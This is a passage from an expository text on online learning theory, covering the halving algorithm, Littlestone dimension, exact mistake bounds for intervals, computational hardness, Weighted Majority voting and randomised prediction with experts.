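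Halving makes only one extra mistake here, but the same idea produces much larger gaps. Take points $x_1,\dots,x_9$ and $z_1,\dots,z_{512}$, and a class of 1,023 functions made up of the function that is 0 everywhere and nine groups. Group $j$ has $2^{10-j}$ members, each of which is 1 at $x_j$, 1 at its own point among the $z$'s, and 0 everywhere else. The adversary presents $x_1$, where the 512 functions of group 1 outvote the other 511. It announces 0 and then presents $x_2$, where group 2 wins by 256 to 255. This continues up to $x_9$, where the vote is 2 to 1, so halving makes nine mistakes. But no function in the class is 1 at more than two points, so a learner that predicts 0 at every new point makes at most two mistakes.

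### The exact value for intervals

For most natural classes the value of $d$ is known only up to a constant factor. The main exceptions are threshold functions and now intervals. Daga and Ramu determined $d$ exactly in 2026 for the class of all intervals on the points $1,\dots,m$, with the empty interval included. Let $P(d)$ be the smallest value of $m+1$ at which an adversary can force $d$ mistakes. Then $P(0),P(1),P(2)$ are 1, 2 and 3, and after that

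$$P(d)=\begin{cases}5\cdot 2^{t-1} & \text{if } d=2t+1\ge 3,\\ 7\cdot 2^{t-2} & \text{if } d=2t\ge 4.\end{cases}$$

The sequence is 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40. From $m=4$ on, doubling $m+1$ adds exactly two mistakes, one for each end of the interval.

Neither of two natural approaches gives the optimal mistake bound for every $m$. The first is to count the intervals: there are $1+m(m+1)/2$, which gives a bound of about $2\log_2 m$. The second is to predict 0 until the first point labeled 1 appears, then run a binary search for each end.

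| $m$ | Intervals | Counting bound $\lfloor\log_2\lvert H\rvert\rfloor$ | Wait, then search | Optimum $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 37 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 46 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 67 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4,095 | 8,386,561 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

With $m=7$, the adversary presents the point 4. The waiting learner predicts 0 and the label is 1. The learner must now find the left end among the points 1 to 4 and the right end among the points 4 to 7. Each search has four possibilities and can force two mistakes, for a total of five. A better learner predicts 1 at the point 4, because 16 of the 29 intervals contain it. If that prediction is wrong, 13 intervals remain, and the learner can be made to make at most three more mistakes. If it is right, the two searches can force four mistakes. So an optimal learner must sometimes predict 1 before it has seen a label of 1.

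With $m=8$ the counting bound is too high, and the recursion shows why. A point $i$ with label 1 leaves $i$ possible left ends and $9-i$ possible right ends. The searches for the two ends are independent, so their dimensions add up to $\lfloor\log_2 i\rfloor+\lfloor\log_2(9-i)\rfloor$. At $i=4$ this is $2+2=4$, so the adversary can force at least four mistakes.

To force five mistakes, the adversary would need a first point where both labels leave dimension 4. The label 1 does this only at $i=4$ and its mirror image $i=5$. If the point 4 gets the label 0, the 17 remaining intervals lie inside $\{1,2,3\}$ or inside $\{5,6,7,8\}$. Counting alone would allow four more mistakes, but forcing them would require another point where both labels leave dimension 3. In blocks of three or four points, the label 1 never leaves dimension more than 2. The adversary can therefore force only three more mistakes,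 so $d=4$.

The counting bound and the waiting learner's number of mistakes are never more than one above the optimum. For $m$ from 1 to 99,999, the counting bound is one too high at 62,063 values, and the waiting learner makes one mistake too many at 50,847.

Daga and Ramu also give an optimal learner that runs in time of order $\log m$ per round. On large domains it groups neighbouring points in pairs and treats each pair as one point of a domain half the size. When the second point of a pair comes up, the learner predicts the label of the first. This can be wrong only if one of the interval's two ends falls between the points, so each halving of the domain adds at most two mistakes. The same method works for unions of $j$ intervals, where doubling $m+1$ adds exactly $2j$ mistakes once $m$ is large enough. The proof assistant Lean has checked the formulas for single intervals and for unions.

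A learner with the best worst-case guarantee can make more mistakes on average than another learner. Daga and Ramu drew random intervals on 4,095 points and presented the points in random order. The optimal learner made 10.96 mistakes on average, and the waiting learner made 8.04. When the data are expected to be harmless, there is reason to prefer the waiting strategy, which makes at most one more mistake than the optimal learner in the worst case.

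### What it costs to compute

Halving can avoid evaluating every hypothesis in the version space if the class has a convenient structure. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) gives thresholds as an efficient case. The learner only has to remember the largest point labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1, and check whether a new point lies above or below the midpoint between them.

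The Standard Optimal Algorithm needs the dimensions of the two sets, which are harder to find than their sizes. If the learner has the whole class as a table with a row for each point and a column for each hypothesis, it can test whether $d\ge k$ by checking recursively whether some point $x$ splits the class into two parts that both have dimension at least $k-1$. This takes about $(2|X|)^k$ steps, and $k$ never needs to exceed $\log_2|H|$. For a table of size $n$, the running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. With a thousand points and a thousand hypotheses, this recursion can take about $5\times10^{29}$ steps.

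There is probably no fast method for computing $d$ from the table. Moti Frances and Ami Litman showed in 1998 that this is at least as hard as computing the VC dimension, which is complete for a class of problems called LOGNP. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, showed that even estimating $d$ to within a small constant factor takes nearly $n^{\log n}$ time, assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the standard satisfiability problem 3SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

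*Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) extended this hardness result to any approximation factor that grows more slowly than $\log n$, for polynomial-time algorithms and under a somewhat stronger hypothesis. This is essentially the limit, because $d$ is at most $\log_2 n$, so an algorithm that always answers 1 is within a factor of $\log_2 n$.

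Manurangsi's proof uses a learner that combines two of the strategies above. Suppose the table contains no block of $t$ points and $2^t$ hypotheses filled entirely with 1s. The learner predicts 0 while at least $2^t$ hypotheses survive. After each mistake in this phase, all the survivors are 1 at one more point, so after $t$ mistakes fewer than $2^t$ survive. The learner then switches to halving and makes fewer than $t$ further mistakes. Hence $d<2t$.

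Suppose the table does contain such a block. If we turn each 1 in the table into a 0 with probability 1/2, the block becomes a random table, and for $t\ge4$ its VC dimension is at least $t/2$ with probability at least 2/3. A fast algorithm for estimating $d$ could therefore distinguish tables with a large block from tables without even a much smaller one, a graph problem that researchers believe is hard.

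These results concern the number $d$, which a learner may not need to compute. Manurangsi and Rubinstein point out that an efficient learner could play optimally without being able to compute its mistake bound. They knew of no such learner for general classes, and the only way they knew to compute the optimal prediction was to compute the dimension.

Their results limit the adversary more than the learner. If an efficient algorithm could always choose the adversary's best next point, running it at most $|H|-1$ times would produce the whole worst-case tree, and $d$ could be read from the tree. An adversary with limited computing power therefore cannot always play the worst case, so they suggest that the mistake-bound model may be too pessimistic.

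Computing $d$ is harder when the learner has only a short program that computes $h(x)$ from $h$ and $x$ instead of the full table. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, and even deciding whether $d$ is 0 is NP-hard. For infinite classes, optimal play may be uncomputable. *On Computable Online Learning* (2023) discusses a class with one function for each computer program $e$. The function is 1 at $2e$, 1 at $2e+1$ if the program eventually stops when run on its own code, and 0 everywhere else.

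This class has $d=1$. An optimal learner may err when the adversary labels $2e$ with 1, but it must then predict the label of $2e+1$ correctly, which requires deciding whether program $e$ stops. No computer can do that for every program. A computable learner that predicts 0 at every new point makes at most two mistakes, so the best mistake bound for a computable learner is two, one more than the optimal bound.

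### Learners with an oracle

In practice, a learner often cannot inspect its hypothesis class and may have only a training routine that takes labeled points and returns some hypothesis that fits them. Theorists model such a routine as a consistent oracle, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle. With this oracle, the learner can predict with one surviving hypothesis at a time, but it can't take a majority vote of all the surviving hypotheses or compare the Littlestone dimensions of two parts of the version space.

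Kozachinskiy and Steifer's *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) studies learners that can access the class only through an oracle, which returns a hypothesis that fits the examples seen so far. It describes one that makes $O(256^d)$ mistakes whatever the class, and shows that no such learner can guarantee fewer than $3^d$. For $d=5$ that is at least 243 mistakes, against 5 for a learner that knows the class. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025), prove that even when learners can submit any sample to the oracle, an adversary can force on the order of $2^d$ mistakes on any learner that makes finitely many calls.

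The outcome also depends on which of the fitting hypotheses the oracle returns. *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026) studies thresholds on $T$ points whose order the learner doesn't know, though the learner sees the list of points in advance. Here $d$ is about $\log_2 T$. If the oracle always returns the fitting threshold with the fewest 1s, the adversary can force any deterministic learner's mistakes and oracle calls to total at least $T-1$. The learner of Attias and colleagues, which makes its calls at random, averages only about $\log T$ mistakes and $\log T$ calls.

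If the oracle instead returns the middle threshold among those that fit, a deterministic learner also makes at most $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ mistakes and at most as many calls. The middle threshold agrees with at least half of the fitting thresholds at every point, so a learner that follows it and asks for a new one after each mistake is running the halving algorithm without counting votes.

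## Weighted majority voting when every expert errs

The Weighted Majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth gives each expert an initial weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by a fixed number $\beta$, with $0\le\beta<1$, each time the expert errs. When $\beta>0$, every expert stays in the vote.

1. It adds up the weights of the experts who predict 0 and of those who predict 1, and predicts the value with the larger total. It breaks a tie either way.
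2. Once it sees the outcome, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by $\beta$.

An expert with $j$ mistakes therefore has weight $\beta^j$. If $\beta=0$, a single mistake reduces the weight to 0, so only votes from experts in the version space count, and the algorithm is the halving algorithm. If $\beta>0$, an expert's weight stays positive however many mistakes it makes.

In the run with the wrong label, halving deleted expert H in round 2 and had no experts left after round 4. Here is the same run with $\beta=1/2$ and ties broken in favour of 0.

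| Round | Recorded outcome | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Prediction | H's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 (wrong) | 3 | 3 | 0 (tie) | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 9/4 | 9/4 | 0 (tie) | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 23/8 | 1 | 1/2 |

The learner makes three mistakes, as halving did. But H still has half its initial weight, as does F, which also has one recorded mistake. The other six experts have weights between 1/16 and 1/4.

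### The mistake bound

The proof tracks the experts' total weight $W$, just as the proof for halving tracked the number of surviving experts. It bounds $W$ from above using the learner's mistakes and from below using the best expert's mistakes.

At the start $W=N$. In each round, let $q$ be the total weight of the experts who were wrong. The update replaces $q$ by $\beta q$, so $W$ becomes $W-(1-\beta)q$, and it never grows. If the learner was wrong, it sided with the heavier group, so $q\ge W/2$ and the new total is at most

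$$W-(1-\beta)\frac W2=\frac{1+\beta}{2}\,W .$$

After $M$ mistakes by the learner, the total is therefore at most $N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M$. The best expert has made $k$ mistakes and has weight $\beta^k$, which is part of the total. Hence

$$\beta^k\le N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M .$$

Taking logarithms and moving the negative terms across gives

$$M\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}\le k\ln\frac1\beta+\ln N,$$

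and dividing by the logarithm on the left gives the bound:

$$M\le\frac{k\ln(1/\beta)+\ln N}{\ln\bigl(2/(1+\beta)\bigr)} .$$

With $\beta=1/2$, each mistake by the learner removes at least a quarter of the total weight. Since $\ln 2/\ln(4/3)\approx2.41$, the bound becomes the one in *Learning from Experts*,

$$M\le 2.41\,(k+\log_2 N).$$

With 1,024 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, this gives 48 mistakes. The bound for iterated halving is 120.

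The argument also works from the middle of a game. After round 4 of the run above, the total weight is 31/16 and H has weight 1/2. If H never errs again, the learner makes at most four more mistakes, because a fifth would push the total below H's weight. By contrast, the halving learner that predicts 0 once its pool is empty could be wrong in every later round.

Littlestone and Warmuth's version changes the weights only when the learner is wrong. The same bound holds because the best expert's weight is still at least $\beta^k$.

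### Choosing β

A small $\beta$ shifts weight to the good experts quickly, but it also sharply cuts a good expert's weight after a single error. The table gives the bound for 16 experts, rounded down. The bound is $k$ times its factor, plus a fixed term that comes from $\ln N$.

| Learner | Factor on $k$ | Fixed cost | $k=0$ | $k=5$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated halving | 5 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 254 |
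| $\beta=1/4$ | 2.95 | 5.9 | 5 | 20 | 153 |
| $\beta=1/2$ | 2.41 | 9.6 | 9 | 21 | 130 |
| $\beta=3/4$ | 2.15 | 20.8 | 20 | 31 | 128 |

The more mistakes the best expert makes, the larger $\beta$ should be. For $k=50$ the best choice is about 0.65, which gives 126.

To see what happens as $\beta$ approaches 1, write $\beta=1-\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. Then $\ln(1/\beta)$ is about $\varepsilon$ and $\ln(2/(1+\beta))$ is about $\varepsilon/2$. The factor on $k$ falls towards 2, while the fixed cost grows like $2\ln N/\varepsilon$. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, state the bound in a simpler and slightly weaker form for $\varepsilon\le1/2$:

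$$M\le 2(1+\varepsilon)k+\frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon}.$$

The two terms that depend on $\varepsilon$ are equal when $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln N/k}$, and the bound is then

$$M\le 2k+4\sqrt{k\ln N},$$

provided that $k\ge4\ln N$. With 16 experts and $k=5{,}000$, this is 10,470 mistakes, or about 2.09 for each mistake by the best expert.

This choice of $\varepsilon$ requires the learner to know $k$ in advance. Elad Hazan points out in his *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimization for machine learning that a learner can get a bound of the same order without knowing $k$. Littlestone and Warmuth kept $\beta$ fixed, but suggested raising it slowly when the data contain statistical noise.

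### Several good experts

The proof uses only the weight of the best expert. If several experts do well, their combined weight gives a better lower bound on $W$. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ experts make at most $k$ mistakes each. Together they weigh at least $n\beta^k$, so the bound improves to

$$M\le\frac{k\ln(1/\beta)+\ln(N/n)}{\ln\bigl(2/(1+\beta)\bigr)} .$$

With 1,024 experts and $\beta=1/2$, the learner makes at most 36 mistakes if one expert makes at most $k=5$, and at most 19 if 128 experts do. The learner doesn't need to know which experts these are or how many there are. Copying every expert doubles both $N$ and $n$, so the bound doesn't change.

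Littlestone and Warmuth also show that $k$ can be the average number of mistakes in the group instead of the largest. This works because the average of the weights $\beta^{k_i}$ is at least $\beta$ raised to the average of the $k_i$.

A learner can use weighted majority voting to try several settings of another algorithm at once, because extra experts add little to these bounds. Littlestone and Warmuth give the example of a function of $n$ variables that is 1 when at least $r$ of some $s$ relevant variables are 1. Littlestone's earlier algorithm Winnow learns such functions with a number of mistakes of order $s\,r_0\log n$ if it starts from a guess $r_0$ that is at least $r$, but it may make far more if the guess is too small. The learner therefore runs copies of Winnow with the guesses 1, 2, 4 and so on, and uses them as the experts. One of the guesses lies between $r$ and $2r$. With 1,000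 variables there are 11 copies, and for $\beta=1/2$ the learner makes at most 2.41 times as many mistakes as the best copy, plus 8.

The best expert may also change during the game. By then the new best expert may have so little weight that the learner needs many rounds to start following it. To limit this delay, Littlestone and Warmuth reduce a weight only while it is above a fixed fraction of the average weight. If the game divides into $s$ stretches with a different best expert in each, the number of mistakes is at most of order $s\ln N$ plus the sum of those experts' mistakes in their own stretches.

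### Unequal weights and infinite pools

The experts can also start with unequal weights. If expert $i$ starts with weight $w_i$, the weights add up to 1 and the expert makes $k_i$ mistakes, the bound is

$$M\le\frac{k_i\ln(1/\beta)+\ln(1/w_i)}{\ln\bigl(2/(1+\beta)\bigr)} ,$$

and it holds for every $i$ at once. The learner therefore gets the smallest of these bounds, and that need not come from the expert with the fewest mistakes.

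Unequal weights make it possible to favour some experts, and Littlestone and Warmuth worked out how far this can go when one expert is perfect and the adversary may choose the advice freely. Let $M_i$ be the number of mistakes that the learner is allowed if expert $i$ turns out to be the perfect one. A deterministic learner can keep to all of these limits exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^N 2^{-M_i}<2 ,$$

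and in that case the weighted vote with $\beta=0$ and starting weights $2^{-M_i}$ does so. With eight experts, the learner can be allowed no mistakes for expert A and three for each of the others, because $1+7/8<2$. Expert A starts with weight 1 and the others have 7/8 between them, so the learner follows A until A errs. At most seven experts are then left, and they can cost it at most two further mistakes. The learner gets this protection for A free of charge, since three is also the best bound when it treats all eight alike.

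The method extends to a countably infinite pool, as it did for halving. A computer cannot update infinitely many weights, so the version for infinite pools works with a finite list of active experts. After each mistake it extends the list until the starting weights of all the experts still missing are too small to matter. With $\beta=1/2$ and starting weights $1/(i(i+1))$, this learner makes at most

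$$2.41\,\bigl(\log_2(i(i+1))+k_i+1\bigr)$$

mistakes for every $i$. Suppose expert 1,000,000 is perfect and expert 10 makes 20 mistakes. The perfect expert gives a bound of 98, while expert 10 gives a bound of 66.

The list can become very long, with about 3 billion experts after the learner has made 50 mistakes. Starting weights of $2^{-i}$ would reduce this to 32, but would also replace the term $\log_2(i(i+1))$ in the bound with $i$. Littlestone and Warmuth recommend these weights when later experts in the pool are expected to make more mistakes, because the term $i$ then adds little to the bound.

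### The factor 2 and linear regret

None of these variants brings the factor on $k$ down to 2, and no deterministic learner can get below 2. The lower bound follows from a game with two experts, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1. The adversary contradicts every prediction the learner makes, so the learner errs in all $T$ rounds while the better expert errs in $k\le T/2$ of them, which gives $M\ge 2k$.

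Adding a constant to the bound does not allow a factor below 2. Suppose a deterministic learner could guarantee at most $ck+C$ mistakes for some $c<2$ and some constant $C$. In this game that would mean $T\le cT/2+C$, which is false when $T>2C/(2-c)$.

The weighted vote does this badly on a simple sequence. If ties go to 0 and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, the learner predicts 0 in round 1 and is wrong. The expert who always predicts 1 now has more weight, so the learner predicts 1 in round 2 and is wrong again. The two experts then have equal weight, and the cycle repeats. The value of $\beta$ makes no difference, as long as it is positive.

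Littlestone and Warmuth combine this argument with Littlestone's mistake trees to get a lower bound for every class of at least two functions. Let $d$ be the class's Littlestone dimension. The adversary first follows a mistake tree of depth $d$ for $d-1$ rounds, forcing a mistake in each. Two functions that fit all the labels so far still disagree at the next point of the tree. The adversary then presents this same point $2k+1$ times and contradicts the learner every time. One of the two functions is wrong on at most $k$ of these rounds, so the learner has made

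$$(d-1)+(2k+1)=d+2k$$

mistakes on a sequence where some function makes at most $k$. The argument requires the same point to appear with different labels, as happens when the labels contain errors or the point leaves out information that affects the outcome.

For $N$ experts whose advice the adversary may choose freely, $d=\lfloor\log_2N\rfloor$. With 16 experts, the lower bounds for $k=0$, 5 and 50 are 4, 14 and 104 mistakes, and the weighted vote with $\beta=1/2$ has upper bounds of 9, 21 and 130. Whenever $N$ is a power of two, the vote with $\beta=1/2$ is within a factor of 2.41 of the best possible bound for every $k$, without any tuning. A learner that knows $k$ in advance can use a deterministic rule with a smaller mistake bound. The gap can be much larger for a hypothesis class $H$, because the upper bound depends on $\log_2|H|$ and the lower bound on $d$. For a million single-point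 functions, $\log_2|H|$ is about 20 and $d$ is 1.

In the game with the two constant experts, the regret $M-k$ is at least $T/2$, so it grows linearly with the number of rounds. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, calls this Cover's impossibility result.

How much this matters depends on how good the best expert is. Suppose there are 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, and the best expert is wrong in 1% of them. With $\beta=0.6$ the learner makes at most 259 mistakes, so its regret is at most 159, or 1.6% of the rounds. If the best expert is wrong in 40% of the rounds, the same formula gives a bound of 9,187 mistakes, while a learner that always predicts 1/2 loses only 5,000. Always predicting 1/2 has the better guarantee whenever the best expert errs in more than a quarter of the rounds, because the factor on $k$ is always above 2.

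Weighted majority is weakest when the vote is close. If 51% of the weight is on 1, the learner predicts 1 with certainty. When that is wrong, it loses a full point, although only about half of the weight was on the wrong side. Randomised weighted majority predicts 1 with probability 0.51 in such a round, which can bring the factor on $k$ arbitrarily close to 1.

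## Randomised prediction when one expert is perfect

Halving does worst when the surviving experts split evenly. In such a round, a randomised learner can predict each outcome with probability 1/2. Its expected loss is 1/2 whatever the outcome, and half of the survivors are eliminated. If 1,024 experts split evenly in every round until one remains, this learner's expected total loss is 5, while halving can make 10 mistakes. When the split is uneven, the right probability is less obvious because it depends on how many experts would survive each outcome.

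### Randomising saves at most half

Take any randomised learner whose total loss is at most $M$ on every allowed sequence, and round its predictions: predict 1 if $p_t>1/2$ and 0 otherwise. This gives a deterministic learner. Whenever it errs, the original learner had put probability at least 1/2 on the wrong value, so it lost at least 1/2 in that round. The rounded learner therefore makes at most $2M$ mistakes. Since a deterministic learner is also a special case of a randomised one, the best guarantees of the two kinds satisfy

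$$\tfrac12\,M_{\text{det}}\;\le\;M_{\text{rand}}\;\le\;M_{\text{det}} .$$

The argument works for any hypothesis class, and also when the best expert makes up to $k$ mistakes. In the realizable case, $M_{\text{det}}$ is the Littlestone dimension $d$, so the best expected loss lies between $d/2$ and $d$.

A factor of 2 can still matter a lot. Filmus and colleagues give the example of a randomised learner that errs in 25% of rounds. Rounding it guarantees only a 50% error rate, which the learner could get by tossing a coin.

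### How far to trust the majority

Suppose $n$ experts survive and a share $x\ge1/2$ of them agree on a prediction. Halving follows this majority with probability 1. A learner that copies a survivor picked at random follows it with probability $x$. Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, describe a rule between the two, which follows the majority with probability

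$$p=1+\log_4 x .$$

An even split gives $p=1/2$, and a unanimous vote gives $p=1$. The rule loses at most $\log_4 N=\tfrac12\log_2 N$ on every sequence that some expert predicts perfectly.

The proof uses $\log_4 n$ as an upper bound on the total loss still to come. In each round, the loss plus the new bound must not exceed the old bound.

- If the majority is right, the learner loses $1-p=-\log_4 x$, and $xn$ experts survive. The loss and the new budget add up to exactly $\log_4 n$.
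- If the minority is right, the learner loses $p=1+\log_4 x$, and $(1-x)n$ experts survive. The sum is $\log_4 n+\log_4\bigl(4x(1-x)\bigr)$, which is at most $\log_4 n$ because $x(1-x)\le1/4$.

The budget starts at $\log_4 N$ and never falls below 0, since the perfect expert always survives. The total loss is therefore at most $\log_4 N$.

The first case of the proof requires $p\ge1+\log_4 x$ and the second requires $p\le-\log_4(1-x)$, so the learner has the same guarantee for any probability between these limits.

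| Share of the majority | Random survivor | Smallest safe $p$ | Largest safe $p$ | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |

Halving is overconfident when the majority has less than three quarters of the votes. When the majority has at least three quarters, predicting its choice with certainty is safe, because a mistake adds 1 to the loss but leaves at most a quarter of the experts, which lowers $\log_4 n$ by at least 1. Following a random surviving expert gives the majority slightly too little weight when its share is between 50% and 100%.

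To find what the random survivor costs, suppose that $h$ of the $g$ survivors are wrong in some round. The learner loses $h/g$, which is at most $\frac1g+\frac1{g-1}+\dots+\frac1{g-h+1}$, since each of these $h$ terms is at least $1/g$. Over the whole game the terms add up to at most

$$\frac1N+\frac1{N-1}+\dots+\frac12=H_N-1,$$

where $H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$ is the $N$-th harmonic number, about $\ln N+0.58$. The adversary reaches this total by making one survivor wrong per round. Picking the survivor at random is already a huge improvement on following one survivor in a fixed order, which can cost 1,023 mistakes with 1,024 experts.

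The next table compares the learners on three runs with 1,024 experts.

| Run | Halving | Smallest safe $p$ | Largest safe $p$ | Random survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survivor errs per round | at most 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Even split in every round | up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All but one err in round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case over all runs | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |

The first run shows that rules with the same guarantee can behave very differently. With the smallest safe $p$, the learner incurs a small expected loss in each of 1,023 rounds, and these losses add up to the full guaranteed bound. With the largest safe $p$, it follows the majority with probability 1 while at least four experts survive, and it incurs losses only in the last two rounds.

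No learner can beat 5 in the worst case. If $N=2^m$, the adversary splits the survivors evenly in each of $m$ rounds and tosses a fair coin for the outcome. Every learner then loses 1/2 per round on average, which makes $m/2=\log_4 N$. For other values of $N$ the adversary splits the survivors as evenly as it can, and the optimum is slightly below $\log_4 N$. Brânzei and Peres, and separately Filmus and colleagues, found its exact value. If $N=(1+\alpha)2^a$ with $0\le\alpha<1$, the best possible expected loss is

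$$\frac{a+\alpha}{2}.$$

For three experts this is 0.75, while $\log_4 3$ is about 0.79. The difference is never more than 0.044. Brânzei and Peres also show that the value stays the same with more than two possible outcomes.

### Trees with branches of unequal length

The coin-tossing adversary can play against any hypothesis class. To guarantee a certain number of mistakes against a deterministic learner, the adversary follows a mistake tree whose branches all have the same length. If it tosses coins, only the average branch length matters, so some branches may end early, as long as every branch agrees with some hypothesis in the class.

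The adversary starts at the root of such a tree $\tau$. At each node it presents the point there, tosses a fair coin for the label and moves to the corresponding child, until it reaches the end of a branch. It follows a branch of length $b$ with probability $2^{-b}$, so the expected number of rounds is

$$E_\tau=\sum_{\text{branches}} b\,2^{-b} .$$

Every learner loses 1/2 per round on average, and so $E_\tau/2$ in total. Filmus and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that this adversary is as strong as any other. The optimal expected mistake bound of a class $H$ is

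$$\mathrm{RL}(H)=\tfrac12\,\sup_{\tau}E_\tau ,$$

where $\tau$ runs over all the trees that $H$ shatters. They call this number the randomised Littlestone dimension.

The learner that attains it is a randomised version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm. When a point $x$ arrives, it splits the version space $V$ into $V_0$ and $V_1$ in the same way, and then balances the two possible outcomes. If the label is 0, the learner loses $p$ now and may lose up to $\mathrm{RL}(V_0)$ later. If the label is 1, the two amounts are $1-p$ and $\mathrm{RL}(V_1)$. The totals are equal when

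$$p=\frac{1+\mathrm{RL}(V_1)-\mathrm{RL}(V_0)}{2} .$$

Both then equal $\tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathrm{RL}(V_0)+\mathrm{RL}(V_1)\bigr)$. This is at most $\mathrm{RL}(V)$, because $V$ shatters the tree with $x$ at the root and the best trees for $V_0$ and $V_1$ below it. So the loss plus the remaining dimension never grows, just as the loss plus $\log_4 n$ never grew in the vote.

If the formula gives a number outside the range 0 to 1, the two dimensions differ by more than 1, and the learner predicts with certainty the label whose dimension is larger. A mistake then adds 1 to the loss but lowers the dimension by more than 1.

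For $N$ free experts, the formula $(a+\alpha)/2$ follows from the theorem. Each branch of a shattered tree needs its own expert, so the tree has at most $N$ branches. The average branch length is greatest when the tree has exactly $N$ branches of lengths as equal as possible. Likewise, a shattered tree for any finite class $H$ has at most $|H|$ branches. The number $E_\tau$ is the entropy, in bits, of the adversary's random choice of branch, so it is at most $\log_2|H|$. Hence $\mathrm{RL}(H)\le\log_4|H|$.

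Threshold functions reach the value for free experts, because the adversary can run a binary search with coin tosses and can choose how balanced the search tree is. Daga and Ramu determine the randomised dimension of thresholds exactly. For intervals on $m$ points, they prove a lower bound that matches the exact computed value for every $m$ up to 70, and an upper bound that exceeds the lower bound by less than 0.64.

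The adversary can cause nearly all of this loss in a fairly short game. A learner that always predicts 1/2 loses $T/2$ in $T$ rounds, so the adversary needs at least about $2\,\mathrm{RL}(H)$ rounds. Filmus and colleagues show that extra rounds of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{RL}(H)\log(\mathrm{RL}(H)/\varepsilon)}+\log(1/\varepsilon)$ are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the full loss. This is because, in the trees the adversary needs, the average branch lengths below the two children of any node differ by at most 2. Each coin toss therefore changes the expected length of the game by at most 1, and most branches have close to the average length.

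### Two extremes

Randomising can reduce a learner's optimal loss by up to a factor of 2, depending on the class. It achieves the full factor for the class of all $2^d$ functions on $d$ points. An adversary can force a deterministic learner to make a mistake at every point, so its optimum is $d$. A randomised learner that predicts 1/2 at every new point and the known label at every old one loses at most $d/2$. The adversary can force this much by presenting the points in turn and tossing a coin for each label.

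Single-point functions, whose Littlestone dimension is 1, lie at the other extreme. With four such functions, $h_1$ to $h_4$, on the points 1 to 4, the adversary presents the points 1, 2 and 3 in order and stops as soon as a label is 1, because the learner then knows the function. The balancing rule predicts 1 with probability 1/8 at the first point, 1/4 at the second and 1/2 at the third.

| True function | Labels | Losses | Total |
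|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| $h_2$ | 0, 1 | 1/8, 3/4 | 7/8 |
| $h_3$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 7/8 |
| $h_4$ | 0, 0, 0 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 7/8 |

The total is the same whichever function is true. The average branch length is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot3=7/4$, and half of that is $7/8$, so the rule is optimal. With $N$ single-point functions the value is $1-2^{-(N-1)}$. For 11 functions it is 0.999, against 1 for the best deterministic learner. Randomising helps very little here, because the adversary can repeatedly offer a new point at which either label is still possible, while a label of 1 ends the game.

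The adversary can use the same numbers to choose its labels without tossing a coin. It announces 0 if the learner's $p$ is at least 1/8 at the first point, 1/4 at the second or 1/2 at the third, and 1 otherwise. The learner always loses at least as much in each round as the table shows for that label, and so at least 7/8 in total. Filmus and colleagues prove that the adversary has such thresholds in every class, on trees that come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

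For the infinite class of all single-point functions on the natural numbers, $M_{\text{rand}}=M_{\text{det}}=1$, so randomising does not help. According to Filmus and colleagues, this can only happen in infinite classes. They leave open which classes have $M_{\text{rand}}=M_{\text{det}}$ and which have $M_{\text{rand}}=M_{\text{det}}/2$.

### Learners that must draw one hypothesis

The vote with probability $1+\log_4 x$ and the balancing rule both blend the survivors' opinions after hearing them. Some learners cannot do this. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, mention classes whose members are a player's available actions, or decisions that are feasible in practice, so a blend of two members may have no meaning. In strict proper learning, the learner assigns each expert a probability before hearing the round's advice, then follows one expert drawn with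 these probabilities.

The learner's chance of predicting 1 is then the total probability of the experts who say 1. It cannot turn a 60% share into a probability of 0.63, because it doesn't know in advance which experts will be in the majority. Filmus and colleagues show that for $N$ free experts this restriction raises the optimum from about $\log_4 N$ to exactly $H_N-1$. The random survivor attains this value, and the adversary below forces it on every proper learner.

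In each round the outcome is 0. The adversary makes every expert who has already erred predict 1, along with the survivor whom the learner is most likely to draw, and the other survivors predict 0. With $g$ survivors, suppose the learner puts total probability $w$ on experts who have already erred. It loses at least

$$w+\frac{1-w}{g}\;\ge\;\frac1g .$$

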